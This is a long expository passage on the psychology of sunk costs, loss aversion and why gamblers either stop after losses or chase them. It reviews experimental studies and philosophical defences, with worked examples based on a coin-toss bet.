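Arkes and Blumer thought that people carry on mainly because stopping would seem wasteful. In one of their questions, a person has cooked two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and can eat only one. Sixty-six of 89 students had no preference, 21 chose the $5 dinner and two chose the $3 one. The money is already spent on both, but throwing away the $5 dinner seems more wasteful.

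Dislike of waste can also stop people from spending. Arkes and Blumer described a printing firm that could buy a bankrupt rival's excellent press for $10,000. When the firm had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students would buy the press. When it had just spent the $200,000 on a press of its own, only 43 of 81 would, although the rival's press would bring the same proportional improvement in both cases. Some who refused explained that they already had a good, new press that had cost a lot. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three later studies of this dislike and replicated two of them. In one of the scenarios that replicated, participants rated avoiding waste as the most important reason for their choice.

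The second explanation is self-justification. Someone who stops has to admit that her first decision was bad, and continuing lets her put this off. If this were the only cause, the effect should disappear when she judges somebody else's project. Arkes and Blumer tested this by replacing "you" in the plane story with a company called Acme. Support for finishing the plane fell from 85% to 64%, still far above the 2 of 37 students who thought Acme should start such a plane from scratch. Self-justification may therefore strengthen the effect, but it can't be the only cause. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* notes that, in recent surveys, people also seemed to persist because of investments others had made.

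The economist Richard Thaler proposed a third explanation, that people keep mental accounts. Paying for something opens an account, and enjoying it closes the account with a benefit to set against the price. Stopping early means closing the account at a loss, so a person may keep going to avoid that.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model, which shows why the effect might appear in some experiments and not in others. Suppose a game pays 10 cents for each minute of dull work, and a person who got in free would stop after 12 minutes with $1.20. If she hates to finish behind, she will still stop after 12 minutes if she paid 50 cents for a ticket, because she is already 70 cents ahead. If the ticket cost $1.50, she will work for 15 minutes to break even. If it cost $2.50, she would need 25 minutes to break even and may give up sooner. Cutting the price from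 50 cents to nothing would not change her behaviour, so experiments that offer discounts may miss the effect even in people who strongly dislike closing an account at a loss.

### Using what is paid for and paying to finish

The theatre and the plane involve different kinds of decision. *Throwing good effort after bad* (Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier researchers' terms for them, utilization and progress decisions. In a utilization decision, a person has already paid for something and chooses whether to use it, as the ticket holders did. In a progress decision, she chooses whether to invest more to complete something, and if she stops she gets nothing for what she has put in.

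A losing run of bets looks more like a progress decision, because the player has to put in another dollar to have any chance of a return, and her loss becomes final if she leaves. The difference is that six lost bets have not brought her any closer to a win, whereas a company that has spent $9 million on a $10 million plane needs only $1 million more to finish it.

She also has nothing left to use, because each dollar bought one toss and that toss has already landed. She is like someone who has sat through a bad play and is deciding whether to buy a ticket for another.

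This affects how much we can learn about gamblers from the experiments. In most projects, the more a company has spent, the less remains to be done, so a manager who carries on may be responding sensibly to the low cost of finishing. The plane story avoids this problem by making the remaining cost the same for both groups. But only one group read that the plane was 90% complete, so some people in that group may have chosen to continue because they like to finish what they have started.

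### How well the effect holds up

A 2015 meta-analysis combined about 100 results from more than 40 studies of sunk money. On average, larger sunk costs shifted people's decisions by 0.50 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The average was 0.58 for decisions about whether to use something (utilization decisions) and 0.44 for decisions about projects (progress decisions), but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect on utilization decisions weakened as time passed after the payment, perhaps because people gradually wrote off the cost, whereas the effect on progress decisions was strongest after long delays. Familiarity with economics did not significantly reduce the effect in either kind of decision.

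Most of those studies asked people about imaginary situations, and the effect has been much harder to find when the consequences are real. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite field experiments in which people who paid more for a water purifier, a mosquito net or extra tutorials did not use them more than people who paid less. In a computer game that Friedman and colleagues designed in 2007, players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure, then decided whether to keep digging or leave. The cost of reaching an island had little influence on how long they stayed.

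Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, gave people an initial investment in a project and then let them decide whether to put in more to continue it. People who had paid more at the start were less likely to continue, which is the opposite of the standard sunk-cost effect. Yet the same participants showed the standard effect when they answered hypothetical questions. Experiments that rely on hypothetical questions alone may therefore be a poor guide to how people act with their own money.

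Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tried to make the sunk-cost effect more likely to appear. In their online experiment, 1,806 people bought a ticket to a game in which they earned money by counting zeros. They knew the ticket would cost $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50, but learned the price only after buying it, so they could not use it to judge the game's quality. With typical earnings, people with the cheapest ticket made money overall and people with the most expensive ticket lost money. Paying $2 more made people play only 1.1 minutes longer, in a game that lasted about 14 minutes on average. The difference was 0.09 standard deviations. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance despite the large sample, but was significant when the analysis controlled for demographics.

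Their second experiment used 11,328 YouTube videos. A browser extension made viewers wait zero, five or ten seconds before they could skip the advertisement preceding each video. If time already spent made people persist, those who waited longer should have watched more of the video. The wait had no significant overall effect on viewing time, but about 28% more viewers left before the video began when they had to wait ten seconds than when they could skip immediately.

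An experiment published by Soman in 2001 suggested that sunk time influences people less than sunk money, perhaps because they rarely keep accounts of their time. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, submitted their plan for review in advance and then repeated the work with 821 Americans, who again answered questions about imagined situations. In the first study, they found a smaller difference between time and money than Soman had. In the second, Soman had found an effect of 0.32 for money and almost none for time, on a scale from 0 to 1, while Petrov and colleagues found 0.23 for money and 0.32 for time. They also found no sign that encouraging people to account for time as they do for money made the effect stronger. Sunk costs influenced the answers in this replication, but it gave much weaker support to the claim that money has a greater effect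 than time.

Perhaps the experiments disagree because they do not all measure the same thing. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025) tested this by giving 198 people seven of Arkes and Blumer's scenarios. If people had a general tendency to honour sunk costs, those who did so in one scenario should have tended to do so in the others. The consistency of the answers was only 0.57, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Choices about the ski trip and the plane were almost unrelated.

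One weakness of that first test is that the scenario the paper prints as an example is the version of the Acme story in which the company has spent nothing, so a person who chose to build the plane would not be honouring a sunk cost. A second experiment is harder to dismiss. It gave 197 people a different set of twelve scenarios, six of them written for the experiment, and consistency was even lower. Each scenario can still show a sunk-cost effect on average, but a person who finishes a bad meal because she has paid for it will not necessarily keep betting at a roulette table because she has lost money there.

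The strongest recent evidence for the effect comes from an experiment on mental effort. Bogdanov and colleagues offered 36 people in a laboratory and 89 people online a series of imaginary projects, each with a stated 40%, 50% or 60% chance of success. To pursue a project, participants had to solve an arithmetic problem in a few seconds. Some projects then ended in success or failure, while others required a second problem with a new difficulty and chance of success. Participants could abandon a project before either problem. They believed they would earn $1 for each success among five randomly selected projects.

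This task is unusually close to the coin game. Someone who has already solved one problem must decide whether to solve one more for the stated chance of success, which is the same choice faced by someone starting a new project. The earlier effort doesn't make the remaining problem easier or success more likely. Yet participants were much more willing to continue than to start. For a project with a 50% chance of success, the results imply that a typical participant in the laboratory would start about 75% of the time and continue about 93%. Online, the figures were 62% and 93%.

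Whether people had made any earlier effort mattered more than how much they had made. People who had solved a hard problem were more likely to continue than people who had solved an easier one, but only when the next problem was also hard. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that participants had spent time as well as effort on the projects they continued, so either could explain the result. Solving a hard problem may also have made participants more confident that they could solve another.

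Selection also complicates the comparison. Participants reached the second decision only if they had accepted the first problem, so the second decisions came disproportionately from moments when they felt willing to work. Similarly, a gambler who keeps playing after six losses has already chosen to bet six times. Her seventh bet may reflect the same liking for the game that led to her first, rather than a wish to recover her losses.

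These experiments suggest that the player's losses may well tempt her to keep betting, especially if she chose to make the bets and dislikes leaving at a loss. But we can't assume that the temptation is strong, or predict it from how she treats theatre tickets.

### Redeeming past sacrifices

People who honour sunk costs may also have good reasons. The orthodox view is that a past cost is the same whatever a person does next, so it cannot favour one option over another. Critics reply that the person's next choice may affect what purpose the past cost served, or how other people see it.

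The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in 2004 that a person can reasonably want past sacrifices not to have been in vain. She cannot undo a sacrifice, but what she does next may determine whether it achieves anything. Suppose scientists gave years of their lives to a vaccine and died before finishing it. Someone who could complete it might see their efforts as a reason to do so, besides the good the vaccine would do.

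An orthodox decision theorist can accept this, because expected utility theory allows people to care about anything, including whether a sacrifice achieved its purpose. Redeeming the scientists' efforts can therefore count as a benefit of finishing the vaccine, but the person deciding must still multiply that benefit by the chance of success and weigh it against the cost.

The wish to redeem past losses is dangerous when success is unlikely, because each failure adds to the losses to be redeemed. Arkes and Blumer recall that some people opposed ending the Vietnam War before total victory because stopping early would waste the lives already lost. By that reasoning, the case for fighting on would grow stronger with every death, however poor the chances of victory.

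The player who is six dollars down might want to redeem her losses in the same way. This would make no visible difference in the ordinary game, so suppose again that tails pays only $1.50. She now loses 25 cents a bet on average, and each win gains her only 50 cents. To get from $14 back to $20, she would have to win twelve rounds in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 4,096. If she lost even once, she could not reach $20, because she would then need fourteen wins in all and could have at most thirteen.

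The cheapest way to try is to stop at the first loss, which would take about two bets and cost 50 cents on average. This would be worth doing only if getting even were worth more than $2,000 to her, on top of the money she would win.

Decision theory alone can't prove that she doesn't care that much about getting even. But if she cares only about money, getting even has no value of its own. A balance of $20 buys the same things whether she lost $6 and won it back or never lost it.

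### The meaning of a project

Antti Kauppinen (2020) defends giving weight to past investments on narrower grounds. He agrees that caring about sunk costs is irrational, but denies that every past investment is sunk. For example, if a writer has spent ten years on an unfinished novel, those years become part of an achievement if she completes it, but may amount to a false start if she gives up. Kauppinen holds that her investment is not sunk while she can still change its significance in this way.

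The orthodox reply is that the achievement lies in the future, so it already counts as a benefit of finishing. A writer who had produced the same pages in a month would have the same amount left to write. If the ten-year writer has more reason to go on, that must be because finishing would mean more to her. She should then ask whether it would also mean more than the best other use of the next two years, given that a bad novel might not redeem the first ten at all.

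Kauppinen's argument works best when the earlier effort contributes to the later success. The writer's early chapters form part of the finished book, and she may have learned how to write it even from the drafts she discarded. The player's six lost tosses contribute nothing to a win in round seven, and she learned no skill from them that she could use there.

### The story other people can tell

Doody's defence depends on what other people will think. A person suffers what Doody calls diachronic misfortune when her choices over time add up to a worse course than another she could have taken. Doody argues that it is reasonable for her to want others to be able to tell a plausible story in which this did not happen. They may be deciding whether she would make a good partner, and a record of abandoned plans could count against her. The friend with the $12 football ticket has plainly paid for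 nothing if he stays at home, but if he goes out into the blizzard, people can suppose that he just loves football.

People do seem to reward this behaviour. Umphres (2020) reports four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults. Participants rated decision-makers who put more into a project after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. The pattern reversed when there had been no earlier investment. These results held when real money was at stake.

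An economist would say that a good reputation is a future benefit, so the friend is acting for that benefit, not for the sake of the $12. He may still count as honouring a sunk cost under Doody's test. To that extent, the disagreement is about what to call his behaviour.

There is also the practical objection that persisting to protect a reputation can do more harm than the reputation does good, and works only as long as other people misread the reason for it. Someone looking for a partner with good judgment should prefer a person who drops bad projects early. The ratings Umphres collected suggest that many people do not yet think this way, so the friend may still gain by going to the game.

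A player alone with the coin has no one to impress. Even with an audience, she has little to hide in the ordinary game, because anyone who knew the odds would see that she had made six good bets and been unlucky. If tails paid only $1.50, an observer who admired persistence might think better of her for staying, but she would have to decide whether that good opinion was worth losing an average of 25 cents a round.

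### Information, reputation and limited funds

The economists Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argued in 2010 that people often have practical reasons to consider what they have already spent. Past spending may show how much more a project will need. A reputation for finishing projects may also help a firm attract partners, who would otherwise worry that it would abandon them halfway.

Their third reason is that spending leaves less money or time for anything else. Suppose a company began with $12 million and has spent $9 million on a plane. Another $1 million would finish the plane, which would then bring in $2 million. A new project would cost $5 million and bring in $9 million, but the company's engineers can work on only one of them. If the company still had $12 million, it should take the new project, for a gain of $4 million instead of $1 million. With only $3 million left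 and no way to borrow, it can't afford the new project, so it should finish the plane.

Orthodox economists can accept all three reasons. In each case the past spending matters only because it affects something the company still faces, such as its chance of success, its partners' trust or the money in its account. If a thief had stolen the $9 million and the plane still needed only $1 million, the company should make the same choice. McAfee and the Mialons show that an outsider who sees a company carry on after heavy spending should not assume it has made a mistake, but they do not show that the lost money matters in itself.

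In the coin game, the player knows the odds and the rounds are independent, so six losses give her no information about the next toss. If nobody is watching, the losses cannot affect her reputation either. If she also cares only about money, limited funds are the only remaining reason the losses could matter.

Even that reason has nothing to do with getting her six dollars back. The losses have left her with $14, enough for every remaining round. They would change her decision only if she could no longer afford a better bet. For example, if a table with a better bet admitted only players with at least $15, she would have to stay where she was. The friend who took over her seat with $14 of his own would also have to stay, although he had never lost a toss.

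## Why people abandon a good bet after losing

The gambler's fallacy and the wish to recover lost money both encourage a player to bet again after a loss. But in the $1 game, healthy people generally bet less often after a loss than after a win or after sitting out.

### Patients who kept betting

Shiv and colleagues designed the game to test whether emotion makes people abandon a good bet after losing. They compared 19 healthy volunteers with 15 patients who had lasting damage to brain regions that process emotion. They also included seven patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, to check whether any brain injury would have the same effect.

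| Group | All rounds bet | After a loss | After a win | After sitting out | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers (19) | 57.6% | 40.5% | 61.7% | 64.4% | $22.80 |
| Patients with emotion-related damage (15) | 83.7% | 85.2% | 84.0% | 74.2% | $25.70 |
| Patients with other damage (7) | 60.7% | 37.1% | 75.0% | 63.4% | $20.07 |

The patients with emotion-related damage bet about as often after losing as after winning. The healthy volunteers bet less often than these patients after both wins and losses. But the volunteers bet nearly as often after a win as after a round they had sat out, so the large drop in their betting came from losing. People who thought a win was due would have bet more after a loss than after a win, but as a group the volunteers bet less.

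Their caution also grew as the game went on. *The dark side of emotion in decision-making* (Shiv, Loewenstein and Bechara, 2005), a companion paper, reports that the median volunteer bet in 80% of the first five rounds, 60% of the next five, and 40% of the last ten. This is evidence against the volunteers having simply misunderstood the game. A player who mistakenly subtracted the $1 stake from the prize, for example, would have valued the bet at ½ × $1.50 = 75 cents, less than the dollar in hand, and so would have held back from the first round.

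The players' choices are a better guide than their final balances, because luck had a large effect on the balances. The volunteers bet in 57.6% of the rounds, which gave them an expected final balance of $22.88, almost exactly what they had. The patients with emotion-related damage could expect $24.19 and finished with more. The seven other patients bet slightly more often than the volunteers and could expect $23.04, but finished with much less. Sitting out some rounds cost the average volunteer about $2.12 in expected winnings.

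### How far to trust the result

The groups were small, and the 15 patients had damage in different brain areas: eight in the orbitofrontal cortex, four in the right insular or somatosensory cortex, and three in the amygdala. All participants bet with play money, which they later exchanged for a gift certificate, so they could not lose their own savings. People may bet more freely with a windfall, so the retreat from betting could be larger with their own money.

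The companion paper added 32 people who were finishing treatment for dependence on alcohol, cocaine or methamphetamine. They bet in 80.9% of rounds overall and in 81.8% of rounds after a loss. Its figures for healthy volunteers match the first paper's exactly, so it doesn't seem to add a second healthy group. The people in treatment were also about 15 years younger on average than the volunteers, which might partly explain why they bet so often. They finished with $27.20 on average, although the expected total from their bets was about $24.05. A fair coin would produce results that good over some 520 tosses only about once in 5,000 tries, which is another reason to rely on people's choices instead of their final balances.

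Neither paper measured emotion directly, for example through skin conductance. Shiv and colleagues inferred it from the patients' injuries and pattern of choices. There seems to be no direct replication with brain-damaged patients. The closest evidence is from *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage*, which used a different task. Patients with damage in an overlapping region again bet more under uncertainty, but heavier betting alone did not explain why one patient with damage on both sides of the brain did so well.

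The same 15 patients had done badly in an older test, the Iowa Gambling Task, in which the seven other patients had done well. In this task, as described in *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, a player draws 100 cards from four decks without knowing what they contain. Two decks pay $100 a card, but their penalties are so large that ten cards lose $250 overall. The other two pay only $50 a card but gain $250 overall for every ten cards. According to *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex kept choosing the bad decks even after repeated losses.

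Ignoring losses hurts players in the card game, where losses are evidence about the odds, but helps them in the coin game, where they are not. Shiv and colleagues expected that people with substance dependence would keep betting even if the coin game were unfavourable, and warned against taking these participants' results as a sign of good judgment.

### Judging each bet alone

Psychologists have an account of the retreat that doesn't depend on brain injuries. Suppose a player counts gains and losses from the balance she has now, and a lost dollar weighs twice as heavily with her as a gained one. To her, one $1 bet is worth

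½ × 1.50 − ½ × 2 × 1.00 = −0.25,

so she refuses it. If she considers two bets together, she gains $3 with probability ¼, gains 50 cents with probability ½ and loses $2 with probability ¼. The pair is worth 0.75 + 0.25 − 1.00 = 0, and she is indifferent. Three bets together are worth taking.

| Bets | Average gain | Worth to her, judged by the total | Worth to her, judged one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
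| 1 | $0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | $0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 3 | $0.75 | +0.19 | −0.75 |
| 10 | $2.50 | +1.90 | −2.50 |
| 20 | $5.00 | +4.46 | −5.00 |

A person who judges repeated bets one at a time counts every loss double, so she may refuse a good bet because its possible loss weighs more than its gain. The economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler called this myopic loss aversion. If she looked only at the total, wins would cancel most of her losses before she had to count them.

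Loss aversion explains why someone would refuse every bet better than it explains why someone would stop betting after losing. A player who always weighted losses twice as heavily as gains would refuse the first bet too, yet the healthy volunteers began by betting most of the time. The $1 bet looks bad only to someone who weights losses more than one and a half times as heavily as gains, so a player who starts just below that level could stop betting if losing made her slightly more sensitive to further losses. *The Effect of Wealth Shocks on Loss Aversion* offers some evidence that losing can do this. Its participants chose whether to accept lotteries while their wealth went up and down. After a fall in wealth, they were more loss-averse if they believed their own decisions had caused it than if they knew it was random. This may be relevant to the coin game because the player chooses each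 bet she loses.

Loss aversion leads her to refuse the bet only if she also counts gains and losses from her present balance. The level a person counts from is called the reference point. If hers is still the original $20 when she has $14, both results of the next bet leave her below it, so a win removes $1.50 of loss and a defeat adds $1. With losses counting double, the bet is then worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = +0.50, and loss aversion leads her to take it. It may have the same effect on gamblers who chase their losses.

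People do not always give losses twice the weight of gains. *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* reports an experiment with 382 participants in which loss aversion appeared when the gains on offer covered a wider range than the losses. It disappeared when the ranges were equal and reversed when the losses covered the wider range.

### How often people look

If people dislike good bets because they judge each one singly, they should take more risk when they see results less often. *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods* (Gneezy and Potters, 1997) tested this with a nine-round investment game. In each round, participants received new money and chose how much of it to stake on a bet with a one-third chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it. On average, the bet gains about 17 cents per dollar staked. One group chose a stake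 and saw the result every round, while the other chose stakes for three rounds at a time and saw the three results together.

A player who checks the result after every round sees a loss two-thirds of the time, but one who stakes the same amount in each of three rounds and checks only the total sees a loss 30% of the time. Someone who weights losses between 1.25 and 1.56 times as heavily as gains should therefore refuse one round but accept three together. Gneezy and Potters found that people who evaluated their returns more often took less risk.

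The second group saw results less often and also had to commit for longer, so the design changed two things at once. Under expected utility theory, the freedom to stop can only make a favourable bet more attractive, yet the freer group staked less. People seem not to notice this effect on themselves. Charness and Gneezy found that participants would pay for more freedom to change their investments, although they invested less when they had it.

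In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997), Thaler, Tversky and colleagues found a similar result when people had to learn from experience how the investments performed. Those who got the most frequent feedback took the least risk and earned the least. Participants also accepted more risk when the experimenters raised every payoff enough to eliminate losses, which suggests that the losses had been putting them off.

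Professional experience does not seem to remove myopic loss aversion. In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Haigh and List (2005) suspected that the effect would be much weaker among traders from the Chicago Board of Trade, but found that it was stronger among the traders than among students.

Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, studied professional currency traders for two weeks. The traders thought they were trying out a new trading platform. Some saw the price of a fund every second and others only every four hours. All could trade whenever they liked, so the experiment isolated the effect of how often they saw prices. Over the last fifth of the experiment, traders who saw prices every four hours held 36.4% of their portfolio in the fund, compared with 27.4% for the others. Over the full two weeks, the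 four-hour group's profits were 53% higher.

The profit figure should be treated with some caution. The fund was built to rise, and in one week its average return over a trading period was 236%, compared with the 17% that past prices had suggested. Anyone who held more of it was bound to do very well. Only 151 of the 342 registered traders took part in the main comparison, partly because many never logged in.

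In *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk Taking?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2017) posed the most serious challenge to the earlier result. They found no effect of disclosing aggregated returns on total investment in shares when they made the setting more realistic. The earlier result also disappeared when they changed the possible returns or put several days between a choice and its outcome.

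Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, responded with a much larger experiment on 2,245 students. In the original game, students who decided and saw results in blocks of three rounds invested 0.45 standard deviations more than those who did so every round. In five altered versions, the difference ranged from 0.27 to 0.42. The most realistic version had thirty rounds, gains of 25% or losses of 10%, and a balance that carried over from round to round. The difference there was 12 percentage points of the balance.

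Many earlier experiments had too few participants to detect an effect of that size reliably, so some of the failures may have been false negatives. But the students typically finished in about ten minutes, so it is unclear whether the effect persists when days pass between choice and result.

Schwaiger and colleagues also mention a 2021 experiment in which the effect did not appear when the chance of winning was one half instead of one third. The better odds weaken this result as evidence against the effect. With an even chance of winning, a single round appeals to anyone who weights losses less than two and a half times as heavily as gains, so most people would have no reason to bet less, however often they checked their results.

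### Underrating a long series

A player who does think about the whole series may still misjudge it. According to Tversky and Kahneman's law of small numbers, people expect short series to be more balanced than they are. But people also underestimate how balanced long series tend to be. *A Model of Non-Belief in the Law of Large Numbers* (Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond, 2014) describes a 1972 experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky asked people how many heads a fair coin would produce. The median estimate of the chance that 45% to 55% of the tosses would be heads was about one in five, whether there were 10, 100 or 1,000 tosses. That is nearly right for 10 tosses, but the true chance for 1,000 is above 99%.

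Benjamin and colleagues model a person who knows that the coin is fair but expects each series to turn out as if its rate of heads might be somewhat higher or lower. A long series then offers her less safety than it should, because she fears that the whole of it may run at a bad rate. With a typical setting of their model, these are the chances of losing money overall on the $1 bet:

| Number of $1 bets | True chance of a net loss | Chance she believes |
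|---|---|---|
| 14 | 21% | 31% |
| 20 | 13% | 26% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 27% |
| 1,000 | less than 1 in a billion | 27% |

Benjamin and colleagues report an experiment in which Benartzi and Thaler (1999) offered students 150 rounds of a bet with a 90% chance of winning 10 cents and a 10% chance of losing 50 cents. The chance of losing money overall is 0.3%, but the average estimate was 24%. Only 49% of the students accepted the series, although 90% accepted a single bet with the same possible totals and the same chance of each.

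The mistake can even give people the opposite preference to Samuelson's colleague, who refused one bet but wanted a hundred. In two of the three groups that Benartzi and Thaler questioned, more people refused a series of bets than a single bet. In one of these groups, 34% turned down a bet with an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10, and 57% turned down a hundred of these bets.

This error makes loss aversion more costly, but together they still do not explain every refusal. Someone with the beliefs in the table should accept a very long series of $1 bets unless she weights losses more than five times as heavily as gains. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that Benartzi and Thaler's participants would have had to weight losses about 15 times as heavily as gains to refuse the series they were offered, which is far above any reasonable estimate. They conclude that some other bias must also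 contribute.

### Caution that makes sense

Some people stop betting for sensible reasons, such as doubting the coin or needing the money for something else. But ordinary risk aversion can hardly justify refusing the $1 bet.

The cautious utility function −1/W scores 2 on the risk-aversion scale used earlier for Samuelson's colleague. A player with $14 and no other money would need a score of about 4.6 to refuse the bet, or about 3,300 if she also had $10,000 in the bank. The healthy volunteers had not become too poor to bet, since their average balance rose during the game while their betting fell. A stable dislike of risk would have made them refuse from the first round.

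The best defence of the player who stops is that losing hurts. She might reasonably give up 25 cents a round to avoid a series of small disappointments in one evening's game. Doing the same with every small favourable bet would be a poor bargain, especially since she could avoid much of the hurt by deciding on all twenty rounds at once and looking only at the final balance.

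## Why gamblers chase their losses

Losing can also make people bolder. Some gamblers chase their losses, betting more or for longer to win them back. Loss aversion can make a player do this if she still measures gains and losses from her starting balance. But once she is far behind, loss aversion alone would lead her to accept only bets that gain money on average. Casino gamblers chase their losses in games where players lose money on average, so something else must attract them.

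### Counting from the starting balance

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 prospect theory offers an explanation. It combines loss aversion and a reference point with the assumption that people care less about each additional dollar the farther they are from that point. Losing a second $100 therefore hurts less than losing the first. By Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a gain of x dollars has a value of x^0.88, and a loss of x dollars has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88.

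Suppose a player is $100 down and someone offers her a fair toss for double or nothing, which will leave her either level or $200 down. If she counts from her starting balance, accepting the loss is worth

−2.25 × 100^0.88 = about −130,

and tossing the coin is worth

½ × 0 + ½ × (−2.25 × 200^0.88) = about −119.

She therefore prefers to toss, and would do so as long as her chance of winning was at least about 46%. If she had put the loss behind her and counted from the money she has now, the same toss would be worth

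½ × 100^0.88 − ½ × 2.25 × 100^0.88 = about −36,

and she would refuse it. She would then want a 69% chance of winning before she accepted.

A $100 bet on red at an American roulette wheel pays even money and wins 47.4% of the time. The player who is $100 down and counts from her starting balance would take it, although it loses $5.26 on average. If she lost, she would be $200 down, and a $200 bet on red would appeal to her for the same reason, because the 46% threshold applies to a loss of any size. She could end up doubling her stake after each loss even if she doesn't believe that doubling is a winning strategy.

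The kind of bet also matters. These are the worst terms she would accept when she is $100 down:

| Bet | Fair chance of winning | Lowest chance she would accept | Average loss per dollar staked at that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 to win $10 | 50% | 49.7% | 0.6 cents |
| $100 to win $100 | 50% | 45.7% | 8.7 cents |
| $10 to win $100 | 9.1% | 8.0% | 11.5 cents |

A gambler who has lost much more than $10 would still be well behind after winning a $10 bet on red, so she would refuse that bet at a roulette wheel, where it loses an average of 5.3 cents per dollar. She would accept much worse terms on a bet that could win back her whole loss, especially if it risked little more money. Prospect theory also holds that people overweight small chances, which would make the long shot even more tempting.

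### Winnings and the pull of breaking even

By the same reasoning, a player who is ahead should become cautious, because each further dollar won is worth less to them. People are often cautious about gains. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) report that a large majority prefer $800 for sure to an 85% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $850 on average.

Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson argued in 1990 that people who have just won may take more risk because they treat their winnings as the casino's money, which they find easier to part with than their own. They called this the house money effect. They also described a break-even effect, in which people who are behind find a bet especially attractive if it gives them a chance to win back their losses.

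Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, built a simple model of the house money effect. In their model, a loss that only reduces a player's winnings hurts her no more than an equal gain pleases her, and loss aversion begins once the winnings are gone. A player who gives losses double weight refuses the $1 bet if she has not yet won or lost anything. If she is $2 ahead and thinks of that money as the casino's, the bet is worth ½ × 1.50 − ½ × 1.00 = +0.25 to her, and she accepts it.

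The evidence for this is mixed. In Merkle and colleagues' laboratory game, 12 people were slightly ahead before the last bet, and 11 of them staked no more than they had won. That fits the model, but stakes in the game were usually small anyway. Rüdisser, Flepp and Franck (2025) studied 917 casino customers and found that those who received free play at the entrance took less risk than the others. Free play may not feel like winnings, but using it is very close to gambling with the house's money.

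### Losses paid out and losses on the account

If chasing depends on the reference point from which a player counts her gains and losses, moving that point should stop it. Imas (2016) argued in *The Realization Effect* that paying the loss can do this. Until she pays, the loss on her account is a paper loss, which she can still hope to undo. Once she hands over the money, she closes the account and counts from what she has left. The resulting tendency to take less risk after a paid loss than after a paper loss is called the realization effect.

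In Imas's first experiment, participants could stake up to $2 on a die in each of four rounds. A stake returned seven times its value if the participant's lucky number came up and nothing otherwise, for an average gain of about 17 cents per dollar. After three rounds, one group settled up, and the losers handed cash to the experimenter. The other group only saw their balance. Among the 53 people who had lost money, those with paper losses raised their stakes by 23 cents in the last round, while those who had paid cut theirs by 15 cents. Because the bet was favourable, the people who raised their stakes increased their expected profit.

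Merkle and colleagues repeated this experiment with 203 people, enough for at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Of the 115 who lost all three rounds, those with paper losses raised their stakes by only 4 cents, and those who had paid their losses lowered theirs by 12 cents. The 16-cent gap was less than half the size of the one Imas found and was not statistically significant.

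In the replication, people who had paid their losses cut their stakes by about as much as in the original experiment, but people with paper losses did not raise theirs, so the chasing did not reappear. Their stakes fell from 98 cents in the first round to 82 cents in the last. Pooling the two experiments gives a significant gap of 24 cents, but that average includes the original result that the replication was meant to test.

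The effect also appeared after gains, where Imas had not looked for it. Among the 71 people who were ahead after three rounds, those who had not yet received their winnings raised their stakes by 13 cents, while those who had received them cut their stakes by 9 cents. This difference was statistically significant, and Merkle and colleagues found a larger one when they reanalysed Imas's data, though for only 24 people. Gamblers may stop thinking of winnings as the house's money once they receive them.

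Closing an account seems harder without cash. Merkle and colleagues also repeated an online experiment by Imas in which participants typed "closed" to transfer their losses. They found the realization effect again with the original design, but modest changes to how they described the last round could remove it.

### Long shots and even chances

The die game offered a small chance of a large win, so it was a positively skewed bet, like a lottery ticket. Merkle and colleagues ran two more experiments using bets with the same average gain, one with an even chance of winning and one with a large chance of a small win. The table shows the average change in stake, in cents, between the third and fourth rounds among people who were behind.

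| Experiment | Chance of winning | Return per 1.00 staked | Loss left on the account | Loss paid out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imas | 1 in 6 | 7.00 | +23 | −15 | 38 |
| Merkle and colleagues, first | 1 in 6 | 7.00 | +4 | −12 | 16 |
| Merkle and colleagues, second | 1 in 2 | 2.33 | 0 | −8 | 8 |
| Merkle and colleagues, third | 5 in 6 | 1.40 | −4 | −9 | 5 |

Merkle and colleagues concluded that the realization effect requires positive skew. The pattern fits their theory, but their samples were too small to establish it. Only 37 people were behind in the second experiment and 70 in the third, so the margin of error on each gap was about 30 cents either way. The true gap in these games could be as large as the 16 cents they found with the die.

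Skew may matter because it affects the chance of getting even. In the die game, a winning stake earned six times its value. In the first replication, people with paper losses had lost €2.67 on average, so a winning stake of 45 cents would have made up the average loss. They could hope to break even without raising their stakes, which may be why they did not raise them.

In the even-chance game, nobody could win more than €2.66 in the last round, and some people had lost more than that. People whose paper losses were too large to recover cut their stakes by 38 cents on average, while those who could still break even raised theirs by 11 cents. The break-even effect predicts this difference, but with only 22 people it may be due to chance.

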